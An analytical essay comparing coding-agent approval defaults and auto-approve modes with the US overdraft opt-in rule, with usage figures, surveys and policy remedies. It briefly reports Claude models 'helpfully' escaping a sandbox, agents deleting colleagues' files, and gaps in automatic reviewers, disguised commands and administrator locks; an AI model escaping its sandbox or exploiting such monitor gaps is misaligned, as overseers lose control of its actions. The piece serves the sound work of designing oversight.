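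Anthropic's rollout suggests that it wasn't mainly seeking usage fees. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default on its subscription plans, while business customers who paid by use still had to turn it on. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the reviewing model needs. A company that mainly wanted usage fees would more likely have started with the customers who pay them. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic said it was giving administrators time to review the change and planned to extend the default to these business customers within about a month.

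Keeping customers may matter more. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he had started building his own tool to approve routine actions before Anthropic released auto mode, because Nuro's engineers hated watching over the prompts. People who dislike prompts that much might switch to a rival product with fewer of them. This is an inference, since vendors have not published how many users they lose to prompts.

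The risk of blame, however, gives firms a reason to keep defaults protective. Willis notes that manufacturers often sell products on their safest settings, which protects customers from injury and manufacturers from lawsuits and bad publicity. Firms also warn users that anyone who changes a setting is responsible for the result, as Claude Code does when a user turns off all checks. A vendor that makes an auto-approve mode the default cannot so easily blame the user for choosing it.

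Companies' legal risk in the European Union is about to grow. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 8, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It covers AI and other software, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. But it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, which is much of what a coding agent can destroy at work.

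Vendors therefore have some motive to reduce prompts, but it is less certain than the banks' motive. A heavy overdraft user's consent was worth hundreds of dollars a year to a bank, but no comparable figure exists for an agent user who switches.

### Reaching the user

To ask customers to opt in, banks had to phone, write or wait for them to log in. A coding agent's vendor controls the screen where the user answers each prompt, and both Cursor and Claude Code have offered an auto-approve mode there. Users see the offer when the agent is interrupting them, which is when they have the most reason to want fewer interruptions. Willis similarly warned that if the law barred websites from tracking people by default, sites could ask for permission on every visit.

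Employers can limit this access. A company's administrator can set Claude Code's default for everyone or disable auto mode, whereas bank customers had nobody to decide for them. Administrators can also make auto mode the default, as Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, did for all 550 employees.

Access is the best-documented of the four conditions, but its effect is unknown because vendors have not published how many people accept these offers.

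### A confusing decision

To choose between modes, a user needs to know what the agent might do without asking. Users often don't learn this from approval prompts, because a command can look routine even when its effects aren't obvious.

Coding agents also differ in when they ask permission, so experience with one agent's prompts is a poor guide to another's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared six agents and found that Cursor's built-in tools could open files outside the current project without asking, while Claude Code asked first and Gemini's agent refused.

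*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that the only alternative to prompts is often a reviewing model over which users have little or no control. Claude Code users have more control than that, because they can list actions that auto mode must never approve. But they cannot tell from such a list what else the reviewing model will let through.

Willis expects people who understand their options to resist both defaults and marketing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers that gives some reason to doubt this. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

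This does not refute Willis, because people can know about incidents without understanding a particular command. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behavior, and the question was about careless approval rather than changing modes. The confusion is well documented, but the idea that it makes users easier to persuade is inferred from the overdraft case.

### Unsettled preferences

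Some users choose an approval mode to suit the task. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action himself when the agent is working on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are evidence that people can switch deliberately, but not that most do.

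Other users' habits conflict with their wishes. In the developer survey, 65 percent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, yet 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers also reported how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 percent. Either settled personal preferences or habit could produce this pattern.

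*Let the Agent Do It?* gives another reason not to assume that people who switch to an auto-approve mode prefer it. It supports the argument that current products leave people between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy, so those who switch may just find auto-approval the less annoying of two bad options.

### How a low switching rate can hide high exposure

Overdraft fees came mostly from a small group of customers, so the share of accounts that opted in was a poor guide to the money at stake. Similarly, the share of users who switch an agent to auto-approve could be a poor guide to the share of actions that run without approval. In a hypothetical product that asks for approval by default, a tenth of users generate 70 percent of agent actions. Of these heavy users, 45 percent switch to auto-approve, compared with 11 percent of other users. These rates are close to the opt-in rates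 that the CFPB found in 2010 for the heaviest overdraft users and for customers with no overdrafts.

The share of users who have switched is:

0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.144, or about 14 percent

If people who switch generate as many actions as others in their group, the share of actions that run without the user's approval is:

0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.11 = 0.348, or about 35 percent

| | Heavy users | Other users | All users |
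|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of agent actions | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of group that switches | 45% | 11% | 14.4% |
| Actions without approval, as a share of all actions | 31.5% | 3.3% | 34.8% |

The vendor could accurately announce that 86 percent of its users had kept approval prompts, even though more than a third of its agents' actions no longer required approval. If heavy users had given up the prompts at the same rate as everyone else, the 14 percent of users who gave them up would account for only 14 percent of actions.

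Real usage is about as concentrated as the example assumes. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that, over four weeks, the top 10 percent of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text a model processes. Tokens are only a rough measure of actions, but if two-thirds replaces 70 percent in the calculation, the share of actions without approval falls only to about 34 percent.

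The example may understate exposure, because an agent that never waits for an answer can do more. If switching doubled the number of actions an agent took, about 52 percent of all actions would run without the user's approval.

Exposure is a weaker guide to harm for agents than for overdrafts, because each overdraft fee cost a customer roughly the same amount, whereas most agent actions are harmless and a few are disastrous. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, only 0.8 percent of the actions that agents took through the company's API appeared irreversible. A model classified the actions, sometimes without information about what happened afterwards. A useful measure of exposure would count the irreversible actions that no person reviewed and, in modes where a second model reviews actions, exclude those it stopped.

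### Are heavy users more exposed or more skilled?

The heaviest overdraft users opted in most often and probably lost the most by doing so. Experienced Claude Code users also skip prompts more often than new users do, but they may be better at supervising an agent in other ways.

The developer survey supports the more worrying view. The researchers found no sign that developers who gave agents more independence compensated by checking risky actions more closely or using more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, each pairing a kind of work with a type of action, developers who gave agents more independence also approved more without close review.

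Heavy users also divide their attention. Hollick found that 86.6 percent of Cursor's most engaged users had started a new agent conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2 percent of users between the middle of the range and the top tenth. Axios's *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of power users feel mentally "fried" from supervising several agents at once.

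The best evidence that skill matters comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices abandoned 19 percent of such sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent.

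But expertise in this study means knowing the subject of the task, so a heavy user can be a novice at a particular task. Finishing a task also does not prove that the agent did no damage. Experienced users' more frequent interruptions are better evidence of supervision.

Skill can make switching either more or less costly. Someone who reads prompts carefully and refuses dangerous commands gives up a lot of protection by turning them off. Someone who approves everything gives up little, and a user who is good at noticing and undoing mistakes may manage well without prompts. Vendors could separate these cases with three kinds of data:

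- How often heavy and light users refuse a harmless test command that looks dangerous, inserted into their own projects with their prior consent. Anthropic has run such a test only with paid testers in an artificial environment.
- How often agents cause serious harm that the user did not request, per 1,000 actions, for the same people before and after they switch. The comparison should cover similar tasks, because people may save their riskiest work for manual mode.
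- How often users at each level of experience notice the harm and how much of it they can undo.

If harm per action rose most among heavy users after they switched, those users would resemble heavy overdraft users. If it stayed flat or fell, the selection that made the overdraft default fail so many of the people it was meant to protect would not be a problem here.

### An agent's mistake earns the vendor nothing

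Banks earned a fee when a customer overdrew, so they profited from the event that hurt the customer and had little reason to prevent it. A vendor of AI agents may profit from longer sessions, but an agent that deletes a database brings it only complaints, lost customers and perhaps a lawsuit. Vendors therefore have a reason to make auto-approve modes safer.

Anthropic has acted on this incentive. It invited Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode with simulated misconduct, then strengthened the reviewing model. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent, measured across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not.

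The incentive is limited because a user who loses years of work bears most of the loss, so a vendor may spend less on preventing it than the loss would justify. In the study of file damage, 40 percent of the reported harms with a known outcome were beyond recovery. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so the rate for all accidents may be lower.

### Prompts cost time at every step

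The overdraft default affects bank customers only when they run short of money and the bank declines a payment. Approval prompts take up every user's time, even when nothing is wrong. In OpenAI's illustration, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times in 10,000 actions. At ten seconds per answer, that would be two hours of work.

Many people stop approving an agent's actions manually without any sales campaign. Many experienced Claude Code users were already skipping manual approval before Anthropic released auto mode, and the mode with almost no checks remained popular afterwards despite its alarming name and warning. Banks had to persuade customers that declined payments would be a problem, but agent users experience the inconvenience of manual approval directly. A high switching rate among agent users is therefore weaker evidence of marketing than a high overdraft opt-in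 rate was.

The overdraft default also protected customers who paid no attention to it, because the bank could not charge the fee unless they opted in. An approval prompt protects only users who read it, understand it and refuse when necessary. Other users can get little protection from keeping the prompts, and may get more from a reviewed auto-approve mode. Customers who opted in to overdraft coverage got no comparable safeguard against fees.

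### Vendors can change the default themselves

Banks had to persuade customers one at a time because the Federal Reserve had fixed the default. No regulator has done this for coding agents, so Anthropic could change its own default. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Setting the default can work better than a good sales pitch. Willis cites a study of telephone companies' optional repair plans for home wiring. When customers had to sign up, 44 percent bought the plan, but when they had to cancel it, more than 80 percent kept it. Claude Code's present default is more like the overdraft market before 2010, when most banks enrolled customers automatically, than the market Willis studied. The important difference is that auto mode may protect many users better than the prompts it replaced.

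Once an auto-approve mode is the default, we can learn little from the number of people who actively switch to it. Inertia keeps users there, and some will take the setting as the vendor's advice. Others may distrust it. Willis notes that people often leave a default when they think whoever chose it has opposing interests.

### Harm to people who never agreed

An overdraft fee falls mainly on the account holder, although one holder of a joint account can consent for both. But an agent's mistake can affect colleagues, customers and strangers. A leaked key, for example, can endanger everyone whose data it protects. Leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys made up 17 percent of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study of file damage.

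Among the developers surveyed, 49.3 percent worked on projects with sensitive data and 32 percent on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Developers of these safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

The case against the overdraft rule was that customers misjudged their own interests. A fully informed user of an agent may judge their own interests correctly and still choose an auto-approve mode that is bad for other people. Some users limit this risk themselves. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

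### What the comparison predicts

If agents resemble overdrafts, similar users should switch at very different rates depending on how a product presents the choice, as heavy overdraft users did at different banks. A vendor could test this by putting the offer to switch inside approval prompts for a random half of its users. If both halves switched equally often, persuasion at the prompt would matter little, and the time prompts take would better explain why users switch.

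If revenue drives vendors as it drove the banks, those that charge by use should also promote auto-approve modes harder than those that charge a flat price. If both groups promote them equally hard, that would be evidence against the revenue motive, but they could still be doing it to compete for customers.

If the comparison holds, many users will misunderstand what they have accepted, as bank customers did. Researchers could survey users about which mode their agent is using and which actions it can take without asking, then check the answers against their settings. Mostly correct answers would undermine the claim that people leave the default because they are confused.

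The most important prediction is that users who switch, especially heavy users, end up worse off than similar users who keep their prompts. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions found that serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode. This is evidence against the prediction, but it is not conclusive because users had chosen their own modes. A trial that assigned modes at random and found the same difference across ordinary sessions would refute the prediction for auto mode, but not for modes that remove nearly all checks.

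## What could keep an approval default from being marketed away?

Willis considers other ways the law could protect a default that firms want people to leave. These include altering rules, which specify what a person must do to leave, and framing rules, which govern how a firm may present the choice. Willis doubts that these remedies would be enough for overdrafts. Most of them have counterparts in AI agent products, and vendors have already built some.

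All the remedies assume that a person who does nothing stays in the default. Banks undermined this by making customers click yes or no on a screen before reaching their accounts. But a ban on forced choice would not have preserved the overdraft default, because existing customers who did not bank online never saw that screen, and Willis thinks many frequent overdrafters were among them.

### Equal treatment

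The law could forbid firms to reward people for leaving the default. For example, if a bank gave customers until the end of the day to cover a shortfall, it could not limit that grace period to those who had opted in. Willis expects that banks would then withdraw the grace period from everyone, so some customers would lose something they valued. Banks would also have to market equally to customers who had opted in and those who hadn't, either by asking each customer only once or by continuing to send the same offers to people who had already accepted. An existing US rule similarly lets tax preparers ask a customer only once for permission to use their tax information for marketing.

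An equal-treatment rule would affect VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, sessions in a separate worktree (a second working copy of a project) always use Allow all, the level without approval prompts. A user who wants the second copy therefore has to give up the prompts. The copy keeps the agent's edits away from the user's own working files, but Allow all lets the agent call outside services without asking.

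A limit of one request would also stop Claude Code from offering auto mode in one approval prompt after another. Users would lose little, because they could still change modes with a few key presses. But some people who would have liked auto mode might never discover it.

### Effort, experience and delay

The law could make leaving harder by requiring a fee, a long questionnaire or a test. Willis sees four problems:

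- Running such a system costs money.
- People who leave to their own detriment pay the extra cost as well.
- The effort may deter the wrong people. A long wait on hold puts off busy customers, who may have good reasons to opt in.
- Firms find ways around it. If customers had to consent to each overdraft separately, banks might add a box to every card transaction, and customers would tick it out of habit.

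Agent vendors mostly use warnings. VS Code shows one the first time a user selects Allow all or Assisted permissions, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. Evidence from Claude Code suggests that such warnings have limited effect, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in its most dangerous mode despite the mode's alarming name. A vendor could instead ask users what a few sample commands might damage before unlocking an auto-approve mode. But a test can deter people mainly by being a hassle. When Illinois required counseling for certain mortgages, the mortgages became less common for that reason, and borrowers understood them no better.

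Another remedy is to make people try the default first. Customers who spent several months without overdraft coverage might find that they could postpone purchases or arrange cheaper credit. Willis cites a study of Australian bankrupts, who could not borrow for three years. Most said that it took them six to twelve months to absorb the lack of credit and change their behavior. A waiting period would hurt customers who needed coverage during it.

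For agents, a trial period could backfire. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so a month of compulsory prompts might mainly teach people to click "yes". Users would also find it hard to notice the accidents that good prompts prevent.

Delay might work better. A rule could require banks to warn customers of the fee before each overdraft, which one industry consultant thought would "effectively kill overdraft services". Willis points out that people would get used to the warnings, and that banks could no longer charge fees they could not predict, such as one for staying overdrawn. In Claude Code, a user who accepts auto mode inside a prompt stops being interrupted immediately, while any harm comes later. A vendor could delay the switch until the next session, after showing the user which of the day's actions would have run without approval, though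 this would annoy people in the middle of a long task.

### Permission that expires or covers only listed actions

Willis also discusses defaults that return after each use, and agent products offer several versions of these. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, "Allow Once" is the standard answer to prompts about terminal commands, web requests and file access. The user can extend the approval to the whole session or to future sessions, but only for the command, site or folder shown. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar choice between approving one action and approving that type of action for the session.

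An agent's permission could also expire at the end of each task. *Aegis OS* (2026) proposes letting the agent work on a temporary copy of the files and asking the user once, before the changes reach the real project. In a simulation of 50 tasks and 1,500 agent actions, this produced 50 prompts, 94 percent fewer than the comparison system. The simulation assumed that people spend five seconds on each prompt, which is little time to check the result of 29 earlier steps. It did not test whether they would catch a mistake.

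Granting the right permissions at the start of a task is harder because it requires predicting what the agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares models that make this prediction. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11 percent, but left more risk from unneeded permissions. Those tasks would fail if the system enforced the predictions.

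A list of approved commands is simpler, but *Aegis OS* estimates from records of real coding sessions that a typical list would still stop the agent on 28.5 percent of its actions. Lists can also let dangerous commands through. Microsoft warns that disguised commands can evade its matching rules, and many Claude Code users have written rules that allow almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules.

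Lists of forbidden actions depend less on which mode a user chooses than approval defaults do. According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule in Claude Code applies even in bypassPermissions mode. But the user or an administrator has to write the rule in advance, and it may miss a command written in an unexpected way.

### Decisions by an administrator

The law could place an intermediary between the firm and the customer. Customers who wanted overdraft coverage might have to register with a government agency or consult an adviser first. This would slow impulsive decisions and could correct a misleading sales pitch. But advice is expensive, and firms would offer to complete the registration for customers. Willis adds that an intermediary can usually handle only one broad decision, so customers would lose finer choices.

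An employer's administrator is a more flexible intermediary. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes two kinds of control over Codex. Employees cannot override "requirements", which can rule out full access. They can change "managed defaults" during a session, but the original settings return the next time Codex starts. Administrators can set different requirements for different groups of staff and types of machine.

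These locks do not cover every case. If Codex cannot download the company's online policy and has no valid saved copy, it runs without that policy. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, an administrator can block Copilot's `--yolo` and `--allow-all` options, but this does not block narrower ones such as `--allow-all-tools`. GitHub (2026) also states that the block applies only to products people use interactively, not to Copilot's cloud agent.

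A lock most hurts employees who would have used the forbidden mode well. Administrators can also take manual approval away, since Codex lets them make automatic review compulsory. Developers who work alone have no administrator to set a lock for them.

### Wording, menus and public advice

Regulators could try to forbid marketing that exploits biases such as the fear of loss, but they would have to examine every advertisement. They could instead require banks to offer a few standard products under standard names, or to present whatever they offer in a standard menu. The menu could show card coverage beside a credit line and a linked savings account, with the price of each. Willis argues that standard products would restrict what banks could sell, that compulsory names would probably violate free-speech law, and that regulators would have to decide which other kinds of borrowing, such as payday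 loans, belong on a menu.

Standard names could still help agent users. In VS Code alone, the reviewed mode is called "Assisted permissions" for Copilot and "Auto-Review" for Codex, and the mode with the fewest checks is called "Allow all" for Copilot and "Full Access" for Codex. But a fixed vocabulary might not fit a new kind of safeguard.

People often pick the middle of three options, so a firm can also weaken a default by placing it at one end. VS Code's menu runs from Manual permissions, the default, through Assisted permissions to Allow all. Microsoft has an obvious practical reason for this order, and only an experiment could show whether it makes people switch.

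Finally, the government could redesign the consent form to recommend the default, or advertise against opting in. Willis expects banks to reach customers first and to confuse the message by giving overdraft coverage new names. The message would also be awkward to write, because the government chose a default over a ban on the grounds that some people should opt in. If it says that most people should decline, anyone can assume they are an exception. A campaign to keep approval prompts would be harder still, since people who don't read the prompts may be safer with an automatic reviewer.

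### How reliable are automatic reviewers?

An automatic reviewer still protects people after they turn off approval prompts. The vendors' own tests are encouraging. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests from staff sessions and refused 90.3 percent of simulated actions by overeager agents. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 real actions, the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

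An independent test produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key specified what the agent could change in each task. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files. The key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not include that limit. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

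During these tasks, the reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that the key prohibited. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the limits.

| Agent | Prohibited actions approved: original request | Prohibited actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
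|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, with only 24 prohibited actions for Claude Code. Its reviewer was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

The reviewers could hardly have known most of the limits, because 132 of the 143 prohibited actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered. The vendors' tests concentrated on actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as sending private data elsewhere. Together, these results suggest that reviewers are much better at recognizing a dangerous command than at guessing what the user meant to allow. A person who reads the prompt may know whose files are involved, but Yang and colleagues did not test human approval.

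Stronger models did not solve the problem. The stronger model for Codex approved 82 of 84 prohibited actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. A stronger Claude model approved only one of 24, but this was because it refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

Stating the limits helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no prohibited actions in 384 runs. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, while users would have to think of them beforehand. Claude Code's reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

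### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that without one, a coding agent runs commands with all of its user's permissions. Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default and usually confines the agent to the current project. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because turning it on does not widen these limits.

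In VS Code, the sandbox is independent of the approval setting, so it can restrict terminal commands even under Allow all, but it does not cover all other tools. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of more detailed lists of approved commands. The sandbox let commands run without approval, but also without network access.

Sandboxes also reduce the number of prompts, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. But Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that a task requiring the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox does not protect the project inside it, and Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape one. Users can often switch a sandbox off, for example by choosing Full access in Codex, unless an administrator prevents this.

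### Limiting persuasion or limiting harm

Willis has two general objections to protecting a default with consent rules. The first is that rules strong enough to work stop being nudges, which are supposed to leave people's options open. For example, requiring equal treatment could end the grace period for late deposits, and requiring firms to choose from a short list of standard products could keep new ones off the market. Willis accepts that such limits may be good policy, but a government willing to restrict products could regulate the harmful feature directly.

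The second objection is that the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, also protects advertising. Willis read the law in 2013 as requiring a restriction to directly advance a substantial public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A ban on telling customers to "keep" their coverage would probably fail this test, because the government could not easily show that the phrase caused harm and the ban would also affect customers who benefit from coverage. Courts more readily allow mandatory factual warnings, but these often have little effect.

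This objection does not apply to every remedy. Under Regulation E, a pre-ticked box already does not count as consent. That rule governs how customers agree more than what the bank tells them. A similar rule for agents would have covered Cursor's checkbox. Employers and vendors can also adopt any of these measures voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

Someone who understands the risks of an agent, keeps backups and works on their own files should be free to stop answering prompts, though their understanding does not entitle them to risk other people's data. Making prompts harder to turn off penalizes this person along with everyone else. In the numerical example based on Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's theory, raising the effort of opting in from 1 to 5 keeps everyone in the default, including the 60 percent who would be better off outside it. Limiting unsolicited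 offers respects informed users more, since they can still find the setting themselves.

Limits on harm avoid much of this conflict because they work however the firm obtained consent. Over-limit fees on credit cards nearly disappeared after the law limited the fee as well as requiring consent. A sandbox similarly reduces what a user can lose by switching out of the approval default. Vendors still gain from longer sessions, so they have less reason to resist a sandbox than banks had to resist a fee cap. A sandbox can also protect people who never gave consent.

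It is hard to decide which harms to limit, because an agent can do damage in many ways, including through access it needs for its work, whereas a fee is a single number. Sandboxes and deny rules therefore seem the better first protection against irreversible actions, with prompts or automatic review for what remains.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive may encourage safer defaults by imposing liability for defective software, but it does not regulate how a vendor asks users to change modes. NVIDIA's guidance is voluntary.

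### What vendors could publish

The figures Anthropic released in August are a start. They include the share of sessions that began in bypassPermissions mode and a comparison of serious harm under manual approval and auto mode. But they do not show whether heavy users switched modes more often than light users. The harm comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

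A vendor could publish two further sets of figures:

- **Switching by level of use.** For each tenth of users, ranked by how many actions their agents take, the vendor would give the share in each mode and the share of actions that no person approved. It would also report how people reached the mode, whether through the default, an offer in a prompt, the settings or an administrator.
- **Incidents by mode.** The vendor would give the number of serious incidents per million actions, how many were irreversible, and how many harmed someone other than the user.

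The ranking should use people's activity from before they switched, because switching can turn a moderate user into a heavy one. The CFPB's 2013 study took this approach with overdrafts.

Measuring incident rates takes a great deal of data. If a mode causes serious harm once in 100,000 actions, a vendor must examine about 300,000 actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Vendors would also need a common definition of an incident, or a company that looked hard for accidents would appear more dangerous than one that did not. They might object that the figures reveal how customers use their products, though totals for large groups would disclose little about any one customer.

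Collecting data early would help. Banks did not have to report overdraft revenue separately until five years after the opt-in rule took effect, so estimates of how far that revenue initially fell still differ widely.
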